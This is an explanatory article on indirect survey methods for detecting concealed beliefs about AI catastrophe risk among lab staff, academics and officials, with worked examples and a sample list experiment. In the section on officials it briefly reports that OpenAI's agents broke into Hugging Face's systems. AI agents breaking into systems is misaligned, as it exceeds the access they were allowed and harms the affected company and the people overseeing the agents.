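# Indirect survey methods for detecting concealed beliefs about AI risk

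## What a concealed belief is and how it can be measured

Indirect survey methods are ways of asking about a sensitive subject that make an honest answer safer, or better rewarded, than in an ordinary questionnaire. Social scientists use them to study drug taking, vote buying, prejudice and support for dictators. They could also help show whether people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence privately hold a different view of its dangers from the one they state. An AI risk belief is what a person thinks about the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Most of the methods need a statement that people can accept or reject, such as "there is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe this century". Survey researchers call this statement the sensitive item, because some respondents may not want others to see them accept it.

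*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Washington Post*, says that many London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to get the job. This is a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer. Staff who spoke to the newspaper did so anonymously. A hypothetical engineer in that lab privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a staff survey that requires a company login, the engineer ticks "disagree" for the 10% statement. A month later, the engineer ticks "agree" for the same statement on an unsigned slip dropped into a box at a conference. The reporting describes people with a reason to care who reads their answers, but it is about silence and gives no evidence that anyone at DeepMind has answered a survey falsely.

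A colleague on a safety team who thinks the danger is slight might do the reverse and tick "agree" under their own name, because the team would react badly to "disagree".

### Concealment, self-deception, indecision and silence

The engineer and the colleague are both concealing a belief, because each knows what they think and states something else. The economist Timur Kuran calls the same behaviour with preferences "preference falsification". Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

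Researchers can simply ask people whether they conceal their beliefs. Econlib reports that researchers confidentially interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, and 88% said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they truly endorsed in order to get on. But the question counted students who had pretended only once, years ago, and missed those who had only feigned conservatism. Students also had the usual reasons to shade their answers to an interviewer.

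Self-deception differs from concealment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023), which warns that philosophers dispute nearly everything about the subject, describes it as adopting and keeping a belief against strong evidence because of a desire or emotion that favours it. An engineer who has talked themselves into thinking the lab's next model is harmless would say so on the staff survey, on an unsigned slip and in a private diary, so secrecy would not change the answer. The boundary with concealment blurs in places. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) count respondents themselves among the audiences that can distort an answer, since people may refuse to admit something even to themselves. They add that hiding the answer from everyone else does not help in such a case.

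Other people have no settled view to conceal. Blair and colleagues' model assumes that each respondent has one true answer, so it fails for people who hold no particular attitude but answer survey questions anyway. This is likely to happen with questions about AI risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate of doom inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone whose honest estimate ranges from 1% to 30% has no fixed response to a statement about 10%. They might lean towards "agree" when elaborate privacy instructions make the subject feel grave, and towards "disagree" on a plain form. The two surveys would then give different results even though nobody hid anything.

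Some people decline to answer at all. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If others with the same objection also declined, that result overstates how worried the field is, even if every answer was sincere. At DeepMind, the people who stay silent may well be more worried than those who speak.

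### Prevalence and sensitivity bias

The prevalence of a belief is the share of a group that truly holds it. A direct question here is an ordinary survey question, where the researcher can see each respondent's answer. Sensitivity bias is the share who state the belief when asked directly, minus the prevalence.

If 80 of a lab's 200 staff accept the 10% statement in private, the prevalence is 40%. If 30 of those 80 deny it when a researcher asks everyone directly, 50 people say yes, which is 25%. The bias is 25 − 40 = −15 percentage points, and the minus sign means the group under-reports the belief.

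Now suppose an institute also has 200 people, 80 of whom believe the statement, but worry is the respectable opinion there. All 80 say yes, and so do 24 of the 120 who don't believe it. That makes 104 yes answers, or 52%, compared with a true share of 40%, so the bias is +12 points.

Blair and colleagues point out that the size of the bias depends on how many people are in a position to misreport and how often they do. In the lab, 40% of staff hold the belief and three in eight of them deny it, which gives the 15 points of under-reporting. In the institute, 60% do not hold it and one in five of them claim it, which gives the 12 points of over-reporting. A rare belief can therefore be over-reported by much more than it can be under-reported. If only 5% of a group hold it and all of them deny it, the bias is −5 points.

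Misreporting in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving no bias in the overall result. Suppose that in the lab 30 believers deny the statement while 30 non-believers, with a different audience in mind, claim to accept it. Then 80 people say yes and the survey reports the correct 40%, although 60 of the 200 answers are false. Refusals can also cause bias, because the stated share includes only those who answer. If the lab's 30 reluctant believers instead skip the question and everyone else answers truthfully, 50 of the remaining 170 say yes. That is about 29%, a bias of around −11 points without any false answers.

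### When the bias arises

Blair and colleagues propose that sensitivity bias occurs for a given respondent if and only if four things hold together:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or body whose reaction matters to them as they answer. It may be an employer, a colleague, the press, the interviewer or the respondent's own self.
2. The respondent believes that this referent can work out the answer, exactly or roughly.
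3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer.
4. The respondent expects a cost for giving anything else, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

The engineer filling in the staff survey plausibly meets all four conditions. If any one were missing, the engineer would have no reason to misreport. For example, an engineer who trusts the box at the conference still has an employer, but does not expect the employer to learn the answer. An engineer who cannot tell whether management would rather hear alarm or calm does not know which way to adjust the answer.

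Every item on the list depends on what the respondent believes. Google says it does not apply its restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), while researchers want the older agreements changed too. For a survey, it matters whether staff believe the company. One of them told the *Washington Post* that even if the clause is not enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people", and a respondent who feels that way will expect bad consequences whatever a court might decide.

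Employers already appear as referents in this literature. Blair and colleagues cite research on vote buying in Russia in which respondents may have had their employer in mind, who had their own ways to retaliate. They also allow for several referents who prefer different answers. An engineer, for example, might expect trouble from a manager for one answer and from friends for the other. Researchers therefore can't infer the direction of the bias from the topic alone.

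The "if and only if" is a theoretical proposal, not a result derived from data. It helps researchers turn a vague worry that people might lie into questions they can ask respondents in advance about who they imagine reading their answers and what those readers would like to see. These questions are worth asking because intuition about sensitive subjects has often been unreliable. Blair and colleagues pooled three decades of list experiments, mostly on subjects where researchers had expected misreporting, and found that the biases were typically under 10 percentage points.

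### Four ways of asking

Two of the methods hide each person's answer. In a list experiment, researchers randomly split the sample in half. One half reports how many statements on a harmless list apply to them, and the other half does the same with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts estimates how common the sensitive belief is. Nobody can tell which statements a person counted unless they counted all or none.

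Randomized response adds chance to each answer, for instance through a roll of dice, so that no single answer reveals a person's view. Because the odds are known, researchers can still estimate how common the view is in the group. In one variant, the crosswise model, respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, are the same or different.

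The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and they score higher when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) shows that, under certain assumptions, truthful answers have the highest expected score, even for people who think few others share their opinion.

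The remaining approach varies who will know how a person answered. Researchers ask comparable groups the same question and make the answers anonymous (nobody can link them to a name), confidential (the researcher can, but promises not to tell) or attributed (the name appears with the answer). The differences between the groups show how much the audience affects what people say.

Of the four conditions, hiding the answer and varying the audience both act on the belief that a referent can find out. Payment doesn't change that belief, but offers a reward to offset the harm respondents expect from answering honestly. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes an experiment that paid $25 to the top-scoring third of participants, which is not much to someone who fears for a job. But Weaver and Prelec also want answers to be carefully considered,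 and they count carelessness and poor introspection as departures from the truth. Payment might therefore improve the answers of respondents who have not yet made up their minds, which secrecy would not do.

Survey methods that hide individual answers give less precise estimates. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical distance between a survey estimate and the figure that asking everyone the same way would give. It does not measure bias. Blair and colleagues work through a case with 2,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 50% and a direct question that overstates it by 10 points. The direct question has a standard error of 1.1 points. The list experiment has one of 4.1 points, because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the harmless statements add noise. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the figure that asking everyone would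 give. Repeated direct surveys would therefore nearly all report between 58% and 62%, well above the true 50%, while repeated list experiments would nearly all report between 42% and 58%.

### Checking whether a method works

Researchers have three ways of testing whether one of these methods recovers the truth. The easiest is to question a random part of the sample directly, use the method on the rest, and see which yields the higher rate. Höglinger and Diekmann write in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) that most evaluations of randomized response take this form. The comparison alone doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, so researchers rely on the more-is-better assumption. They assume that people may falsely deny a sensitive belief or act but never falsely admit one, which would make the higher rate more accurate.

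The more-is-better assumption is reasonable for something nearly everyone is ashamed of. Höglinger and Diekmann argue that it is not reasonable for cannabis use or the number of sexual partners, which one group may boast about and another hide. Beliefs about AI risk look similar, as the examples of the lab and the institute above were meant to show. Höglinger and Diekmann's other objection applies even when people would only want to hide the belief. A complicated procedure can produce false positives, respondents whom the survey counts as holding the belief although they do not, because people misread the instructions or answer carelessly. When Höglinger and Diekmann used the crosswise model to ask a German online panel about receiving a donated organ, the estimate was 8%, but none of the 548 people they asked directly said yes. Under the more-is-better assumption, the crosswise model would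 have been judged the more accurate method.

A known group total is a better check on a method. In 1952, 74% of the sample in the first American National Election Study said that they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. A method that brought the survey figure down towards 63% would have some evidence in its favour. But the total can be right even when individual answers are wrong, because false denials and false admissions can offset each other, as in the lab where 60 false answers still produced the correct total of 40%. Höglinger and Diekmann found this in their own data on school qualifications.

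Researchers can detect both false positives and false negatives only by checking answers against records about each respondent, such as voter files or drug tests. Such studies are rare because the records are hard to get and usually cover special populations.

Beliefs have no such record. A vote is entered in a register and a crime may leave a court file. But according to Weaver and Prelec, the correct answer to a question of opinion is whichever one best matches what the person privately thinks, and a survey administrator cannot look that up. Later events may show whether people were right to worry about AI, but not who was worried in 2026. The second kind of test is not possible either, because there is no official total for a group's private opinions.

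Researchers can plant questions whose true answer they know. Weaver and Prelec mixed invented names and terms into a questionnaire, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was wrong, and the organ question served the same purpose. A survey of lab staff could include a statement that nobody there could truthfully accept. If a method estimates that 8% accept it, the method is producing false positives. An estimate of zero is reassuring about false positives, but the method may still miss people who conceal a belief. Evidence on whether it detects them has to come from topics with records, such as votes and crimes, and applying that evidence to beliefs about AI is an inference that no survey of lab staff can check.

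## Choosing the belief and the people to ask

For AI risk, the choice of statement can move a survey's result by tens of percentage points. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted the 3,718 answers by topic (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 1.4% of respondents wrote that nothing worried them, though the question encouraged this result by assuming they had a worry. 3.4% named existential risk, the team's label for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had asked 2,778 published researchers for probabilities instead (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

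Both teams surveyed published AI researchers, less than a year apart, so most of the gap between 3% and 40% or so probably comes from the questions. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance, and who thinks AI is already flooding the news with falsehoods, could sincerely answer "misinformation". O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. That is fair as a finding about priorities, but the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers think a catastrophe is likely.

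The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Worries about alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want) had a separate label, given to 4.0% of answers, and human disempowerment had another, given to 1.0%. An answer could have up to three labels, so the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, still far below 38%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar split among 272 experts. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts picked the three areas that concerned them most, but twentieth out of 24 when they rated severity. Part of the gap may come from differences in who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

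Agree-or-disagree statements about attitudes are no easier to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77% of surveyed AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Views on policy are even less direct evidence of beliefs about risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that because they worry about job losses, while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

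### Turning a probability into a yes-or-no statement

To write a statement that people can accept or reject, researchers have to choose a probability threshold. Suppose ten people put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Nine accept "at least 1%", six accept "at least 5%", four accept "at least 10%" and one accepts "at least 50%". The prevalence of the belief in this group therefore ranges from 90% to 10%, depending on the threshold.

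People like round numbers, so small changes in wording matter too. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" excludes the two people at exactly 10% and halves the prevalence to 20%. Public estimates also cluster around 10%. In Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings by AI researchers, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or higher, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. All three could accept "at least 10%", but Hinton would hesitate over "more than 10%".

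Hubinger's figure covers the next decade, and the other two have no date. Someone who thinks the danger is equal in every year and gives 10% for the next ten years has to give about 54% for the period to 2100, because the risk accumulates over about seven and a half decades. Someone who expects the danger to peak soon would give nearly the same number for both periods. If a survey statement has no date, answers can therefore differ either because people disagree about the risk or because they are thinking of different periods.

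"Catastrophe" needs a definition as well. In a survey of national security experts described in its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defined it as an event that kills at least 10 million people. With that definition, the statement from the previous section becomes, "There is at least a 10% chance that, before 2100, advanced AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people." People who mainly fear a permanent loss of human control without deaths would have to reject this. Researchers could add that outcome, but the statement would be longer and people would have to weigh two events at once.

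Even a well-worded statement detects concealment only when a person's private and public estimates fall on opposite sides of its threshold. An engineer who believes 60% but tells everyone 15% accepts the 10% statement both in public and in private. A sceptic who believes 0.1% but says 3% to avoid conflict with worried colleagues rejects it both times. Researchers who expect this kind of misreporting could test versions of the statement with thresholds of 1% and 50% on separate random groups.

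### What direct questions have found

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, picked 99,516 at random and emailed them invitations. They did not pay anyone to take part. Over a month, 7,595 people started the questionnaire, which is the basis for the reported 7.6% response rate, and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited, and 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a consent form and an ethics review, but don't say whether they could link answers to email addresses. Because about 96% of the people invited are missing from the analysis, the results could depend much more on who chose to answer than on how candid they were.

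AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its newest published wave in 2024. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no probabilities of catastrophe. The 2023 wave, the source of the 38% to 51% above, is more fully documented. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the people it contacted took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that feelings about extinction would not decide who replied. AI Impacts also randomly assigned different versions of the extinction question, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The result therefore did not come from enthusiasts for the subject, although this doesn't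 show whether people answered candidly.

AI Impacts paid many of its respondents $50 each. Researchers who pay respondents have to know where to send the money, so a paid survey is confidential but cannot be anonymous unless they keep the payment records separate from the answers.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses, about 10%. Field promised in the consent form to collect no personal information, which comes closer to anonymity than anything the other teams describe. But published averages can still reveal how people in a small group answered. Field's average scores for AI safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so seven people seem to have answered that part. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 4.71 on whether technical researchers should be concerned about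 catastrophic risks. Seven people can reach that average only if none of them disagreed. Most of the safety researchers had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so a colleague who knew which of them took part could tell from a published table that none of them had disagreed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, also had 111 respondents, by coincidence. They include officials whom surveys seldom reach. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the institute's chief executive lists former under secretaries, retired generals and leaders from across the executive and legislative branches, and a partner from the Forecasting Research Institute adds that many respondents currently serve in the US government. Forty per cent saw at least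 a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as 10 million deaths, by 2050. Sixty-one per cent put the probability at or above the highest they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The institute calls the results "anonymized", which could mean that nobody ever knew who gave which answer or that staff removed the names afterwards. A serving official might care a good deal about the difference. The announcement gives no response rate.

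The choice of people can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey that asked the audience of a public event at Harvard nearly the same extinction question that AI researchers answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. Two years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain part of this gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend. Recruiting lab staff or academics through AI safety events and mailing lists could introduce a bias much larger than the sensitivity biases typical elsewhere, which are under 10 points.

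All these teams asked directly. No published study appears to have used a list experiment, randomized response or the Bayesian truth serum to measure beliefs about AI risk, so there are no data on how far the figures from direct questions are off, or in which direction. Before collecting such data, researchers can go through the four conditions for sensitivity bias for each group: whose reaction a person has in mind, whether that audience can learn the answer, what answer it would like to hear, and what harm the person would face for giving a different one.

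### Lab staff

People at an AI company may answer with their managers, their teammates, the press, or the investors who set the value of their shares in mind. How much these audiences can learn depends on the survey. A login identifies the respondent, and in a small lab a breakdown by team may nearly do so.

In 2026 it became harder to guess what management would like to hear. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on preparing ways to slow automated AI research. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so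 that regulation can catch up. An engineer who once expected trouble for accepting the 10% statement might now expect approval. Stated worry could then rise between two surveys even if nobody's belief had changed.

Dissent may breach a contract, since many of DeepMind's London staff had to sign the non-disparagement agreement that Wilkins described. Dissenters can also lose their colleagues' goodwill. Alarm about a company's product might lower its share price, which gives staff with equity a reason to play the danger down. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected that many colleagues would too. Zeteo's editors wondered whether they would still do so once Anthropic's share sale, which the company was then planning, brought in billions. Equity can also give staff a reason to exaggerate the danger,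 because talk of a dangerous technology advertises a powerful one. Thomas insisted that the fear was not marketing, so he evidently knew that outsiders suspected it was.

The best-known report that lab staff say one thing in public and another in private came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Zeteo, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Anna Wang, who had worked at DeepMind before joining Anthropic,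 called the view common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there held it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Several of these people still worked at the labs and were describing colleagues they knew, so their reports carry some weight, but they are poor evidence of how common a hidden belief is. People may have adjusted what they said to Coxon, since someone who plays the danger down for a reporter may play it up for a worried friend. Zeteo picked nine people who were warning about the danger. Staff who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply, and Zeteo's list would have left them out if they did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI,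 who is on the list, wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, so his response to a 10% statement would be a guess.

Hubinger's post is evidence against the idea that lab staff are afraid to speak, since a senior employee gave a figure above 10% under his own name to an audience of tens of millions. But Hubinger's job is to worry about AI, and someone in sales might expect a different reception. The post may also have changed the pressure on other Anthropic employees, because anyone who privately gives 1% would now have to disagree with the company's own alignment lead to say so.

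### Academics

The audience that matters to academics is mostly other academics, who referee their papers and sit on hiring and grant committees. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name for promising too much. It describes academics who came out of that period averse to speculation and remain somewhat more cautious than others. This norm discourages bold forecasts of any kind. An academic who privately puts the risk at 20% might say that nobody can know, and so might one who is privately sure there is no danger.

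In many departments, expressing alarm about AI probably hurts a researcher's reputation more than expressing calm. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, more respondents named hype as their main worry (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers signed in 2023, opens by remarking that concerns about the most severe risks can be hard to voice. The centre was gathering signatures for a cause, though, and the statement's many famous signatories have presumably made such concerns easier to voice since.

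Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Academics may hold a different view because they work further from the strongest systems, they may be more careful about what they tell an interviewer, or lab researchers may be talking up their own work. Interviews alone can't separate these explanations. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so there was little taboo in this group against expressing worry.

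Funding could lead researchers to overstate or understate their concern about AI, depending on who provides it. A group that depends on grants from a foundation worried about extinction has a reason to sound worried, while one that relies on an AI company for computing power may have a reason to sound calm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* also mentions researchers who say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but who seem to live as before. They may be repeating what they think an informed person ought to say, or they may believe it and, like most people with an alarming belief, not change how they live.

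### Officials

Serving American officials have an obvious reason to consider how the administration would receive their answers, and its preferred answer shifted during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down, for fear of handing China an advantage. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). An official who accepted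 the 10% statement in mid-September was contradicting the president, but two months later it was much less clear that the same answer would give offence.

Throughout this period the administration took a firmer position on AI policy than on the probability of catastrophe. An official can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still agree with the Treasury's position, quoted by Axios, that the United States can't pause because China won't. Questions about pausing or regulating AI therefore probably put officials under more pressure than a statement about the chance of catastrophe.

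Elected politicians also have to consider voters. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A member of Congress who thinks the danger is slight might therefore overstate it. Retired generals and former under secretaries have less to lose than serving officials, so comparing the two groups' answers would be a simple first check for concealment. Any difference could also reflect what each group knows.

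The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that officials hold back, because the strong consensus for mandatory regulation in its anonymized survey has not led to broad public calls for it. But serving officials seldom campaign for new laws, whatever they think, and staying silent is different from giving a false answer. The most striking figure for regulation, 93%, comes from the 42 respondents who completed the cybersecurity questions, and it measures support for a policy rather than a belief about risk. The Future of Life Institute, which presses governments to take AI risk more seriously, supported the survey, and respondents who knew this could guess which answers would please it.

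The survey's timing is also a problem, because it closed before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure that such incidents would have influenced the results. Anyone who repeated the questions now with an indirect method couldn't tell whether a difference from the old answers came from changed beliefs or from people being more candid.

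### When groups misreport in opposite directions

Teams in the same lab can face opposite pressures. In the hypothetical lab below, 16 of the 40 believers on the product teams deny the 10% statement, and 16 of the 20 non-believers on the safety team claim to accept it.

| Team | Staff | Hold the belief | Say yes when asked directly | Sensitivity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 160 | 40 (25%) | 24 (15%) | −10 points |
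| Safety | 40 | 20 (50%) | 36 (90%) | +40 points |
| Whole lab | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 0 points |

The bias for the whole lab is the average of the two team biases, weighted by team size: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0. A direct question and a perfect indirect method would both give 30%, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that nobody was hiding anything, although 32 of the 200 answers are false.

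Pressures like these also make the teams look more divided than they are, with a gap of 75 points in what people say and 25 in what they believe. Field found that, on the five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Some of that difference may come from people on each side giving the answer their colleagues expect, and direct answers can't show how much.

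Agreement between groups also doesn't rule out misreporting. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk as their main worry. The true shares could still differ if one group understates the worry and the other doesn't.

Concealment in opposite directions can cancel out in a sample's average. To guard against this, researchers can divide the sample before collecting answers, according to whose reaction people are likely to have in mind. For example, they might separate a lab's safety team from its product teams, or current officials from retired ones, even if the two groups share an employer or job title. If researchers choose the groups after seeing the results, they can usually find some division that seems to show concealment. Each division also leaves fewer people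 in each group, and a list experiment on a safety team of 40 would give an estimate too imprecise to be of much use.

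## How to run a list experiment

After settling the wording of the sensitive item, researchers write harmless statements called control items. A random half of the sample gets a short list with only the control items, and the other half gets a long list that adds the sensitive item. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, and researchers subtract the short list's average count from the long list's.

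The political scientist Eric Kramon used this design in a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election, and Blair and colleagues reprint the wording and results. Interviewers read out a list of things that might have happened to people during the campaign. One group heard only four control items: seeing politicians' posters go up nearby, reading a newspaper almost daily to follow the campaign, meeting a politician about his or her candidacy, and discussing the campaign with a chief or other traditional leader. A second group also heard "You received money from a party or politician". A third group heard the control items and an item about voting for a party or politician because of such money.

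The 622 people with the short list counted 1.73 items on average, and the 653 whose list also included receiving money counted 1.93. Because Kramon formed the groups at random, the second group would also have counted about 1.73 of the control items. The extra 0.20 per person must come from the added item, so about 20% of people had received money.

In the third group, 569 people averaged 1.96, which suggests that money had swayed the votes of about 23%. That is 3 points higher than the estimated share who received money, though the true share can't be higher, because nobody can be swayed by money they never received. But judging by the counts, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya*, Kramon puts both shares at about 20%. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money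 as the list had suggested, but far fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote.

### Counts that give people away

A count protects a respondent only if several combinations of answers could produce it. Twelve of the Kenyans in the second group counted all five items, which revealed to the interviewer that they had taken money. Someone who counts none of the items on a list that includes the sensitive item reveals that they reject it.

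Respondents may misreport their count if the true number would reveal their answer to the sensitive item. Someone to whom all five items apply might say four, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If the control items apply to hardly anybody, someone to whom only the sensitive item applies might say none, for fear that a count of one would expose them, which is called a floor effect. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, show that both effects make the estimate too low.

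To avoid extreme counts, researchers usually include one control item that most people accept and one that few accept. They also include a pair of items chosen so that people who accept one tend to reject the other. This reduces the spread of the counts and makes the estimate more precise. But too little spread can expose respondents' answers. If nearly everyone accepted exactly two of the four control items, a count of three would reveal the sensitive answer, just as a count of five would.

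### A list for lab staff

Control items for AI lab staff are hard to write because the AI statement can change how people respond to them. Forecasts fit well beside a statement about the year 2100, but an engineer who has just read about an AI catastrophe may reconsider what cars or hospitals will be like in 2040. A control item about another disaster, such as a pandemic, would make the AI statement less conspicuous, but people might then weigh the two dangers against each other. Blair and Imai recommend clear statements on which respondents have strong opinions, so that the sensitive item doesn't affect their answers. Opinions about present-day science and technology are a reasonable compromise.

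The long list might read as follows:

*Here are some opinions about science and technology. How many of them do you agree with? Please give only the number, and don't say which ones.*

- *Every school pupil should learn some statistics.*
- *Supersonic passenger flights are worth the extra noise and fuel.*
- *Space agencies should send people to Mars within the next twenty years.*
- *The money spent on crewed space flight would do more good in medical research.*
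- *There is at least a 10% chance that, before 2100, advanced AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people.*

Most staff would probably accept the first statement and few the second, while those who accept the third would tend to reject the fourth. The short list has only these four. Each respondent sees the statements in random order, so the AI item isn't always last. The statements have bullets instead of numbers because a hurried reader might otherwise type "5" to mean the fifth statement.

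The AI item is still the longest statement and the only one about mass death. Dropping the date and the death toll would make it less conspicuous but vaguer.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers recruit 800 staff from several labs and give each list to 400 of them. The invented results look like this:

| Count | People with the short list | People with the long list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
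| 1 | 116 | 84 |
| 2 | 172 | 148 |
| 3 | 84 | 110 |
| 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 5 | not possible | 6 |
| **Total people** | 400 | 400 |
| **Average count** | 1.90 | 2.25 |

The difference between the averages is 2.25 − 1.90 = 0.35, so an estimated 35% of respondents hold the belief. Six people counted all five statements, which revealed that they accepted the AI item. If all six had said four instead, the long-list total would have fallen from 900 to 894 and the estimate from 35% to 33.5%, so ceiling effects matter little when so few people are near the top of the list.

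To find out whether anyone is hiding the belief, the researchers also need answers to a direct question. After the list, they ask the 400 people with the short list whether they agree with the AI statement, and 88 (22%) say yes. They don't ask the people with the long list, because seeing the statement there might affect their answers. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes an online study in which the longer list shifted direct answers about CNN by about 10 points. A repeat of the study ten months later found the shift again.

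The estimated sensitivity bias is 22 − 35 = −13 points. The standard error is about 7 points for the list estimate, 2 for the direct question and 7 for the difference between them. Two standard errors either side of −13 gives a range from −27 to +1. This range is consistent with more than half of the believers denying their view and with nobody denying it. Researchers can narrow it by surveying more people, by using a double list (in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive item is on one of them), or by combining the list and direct answers statistically.

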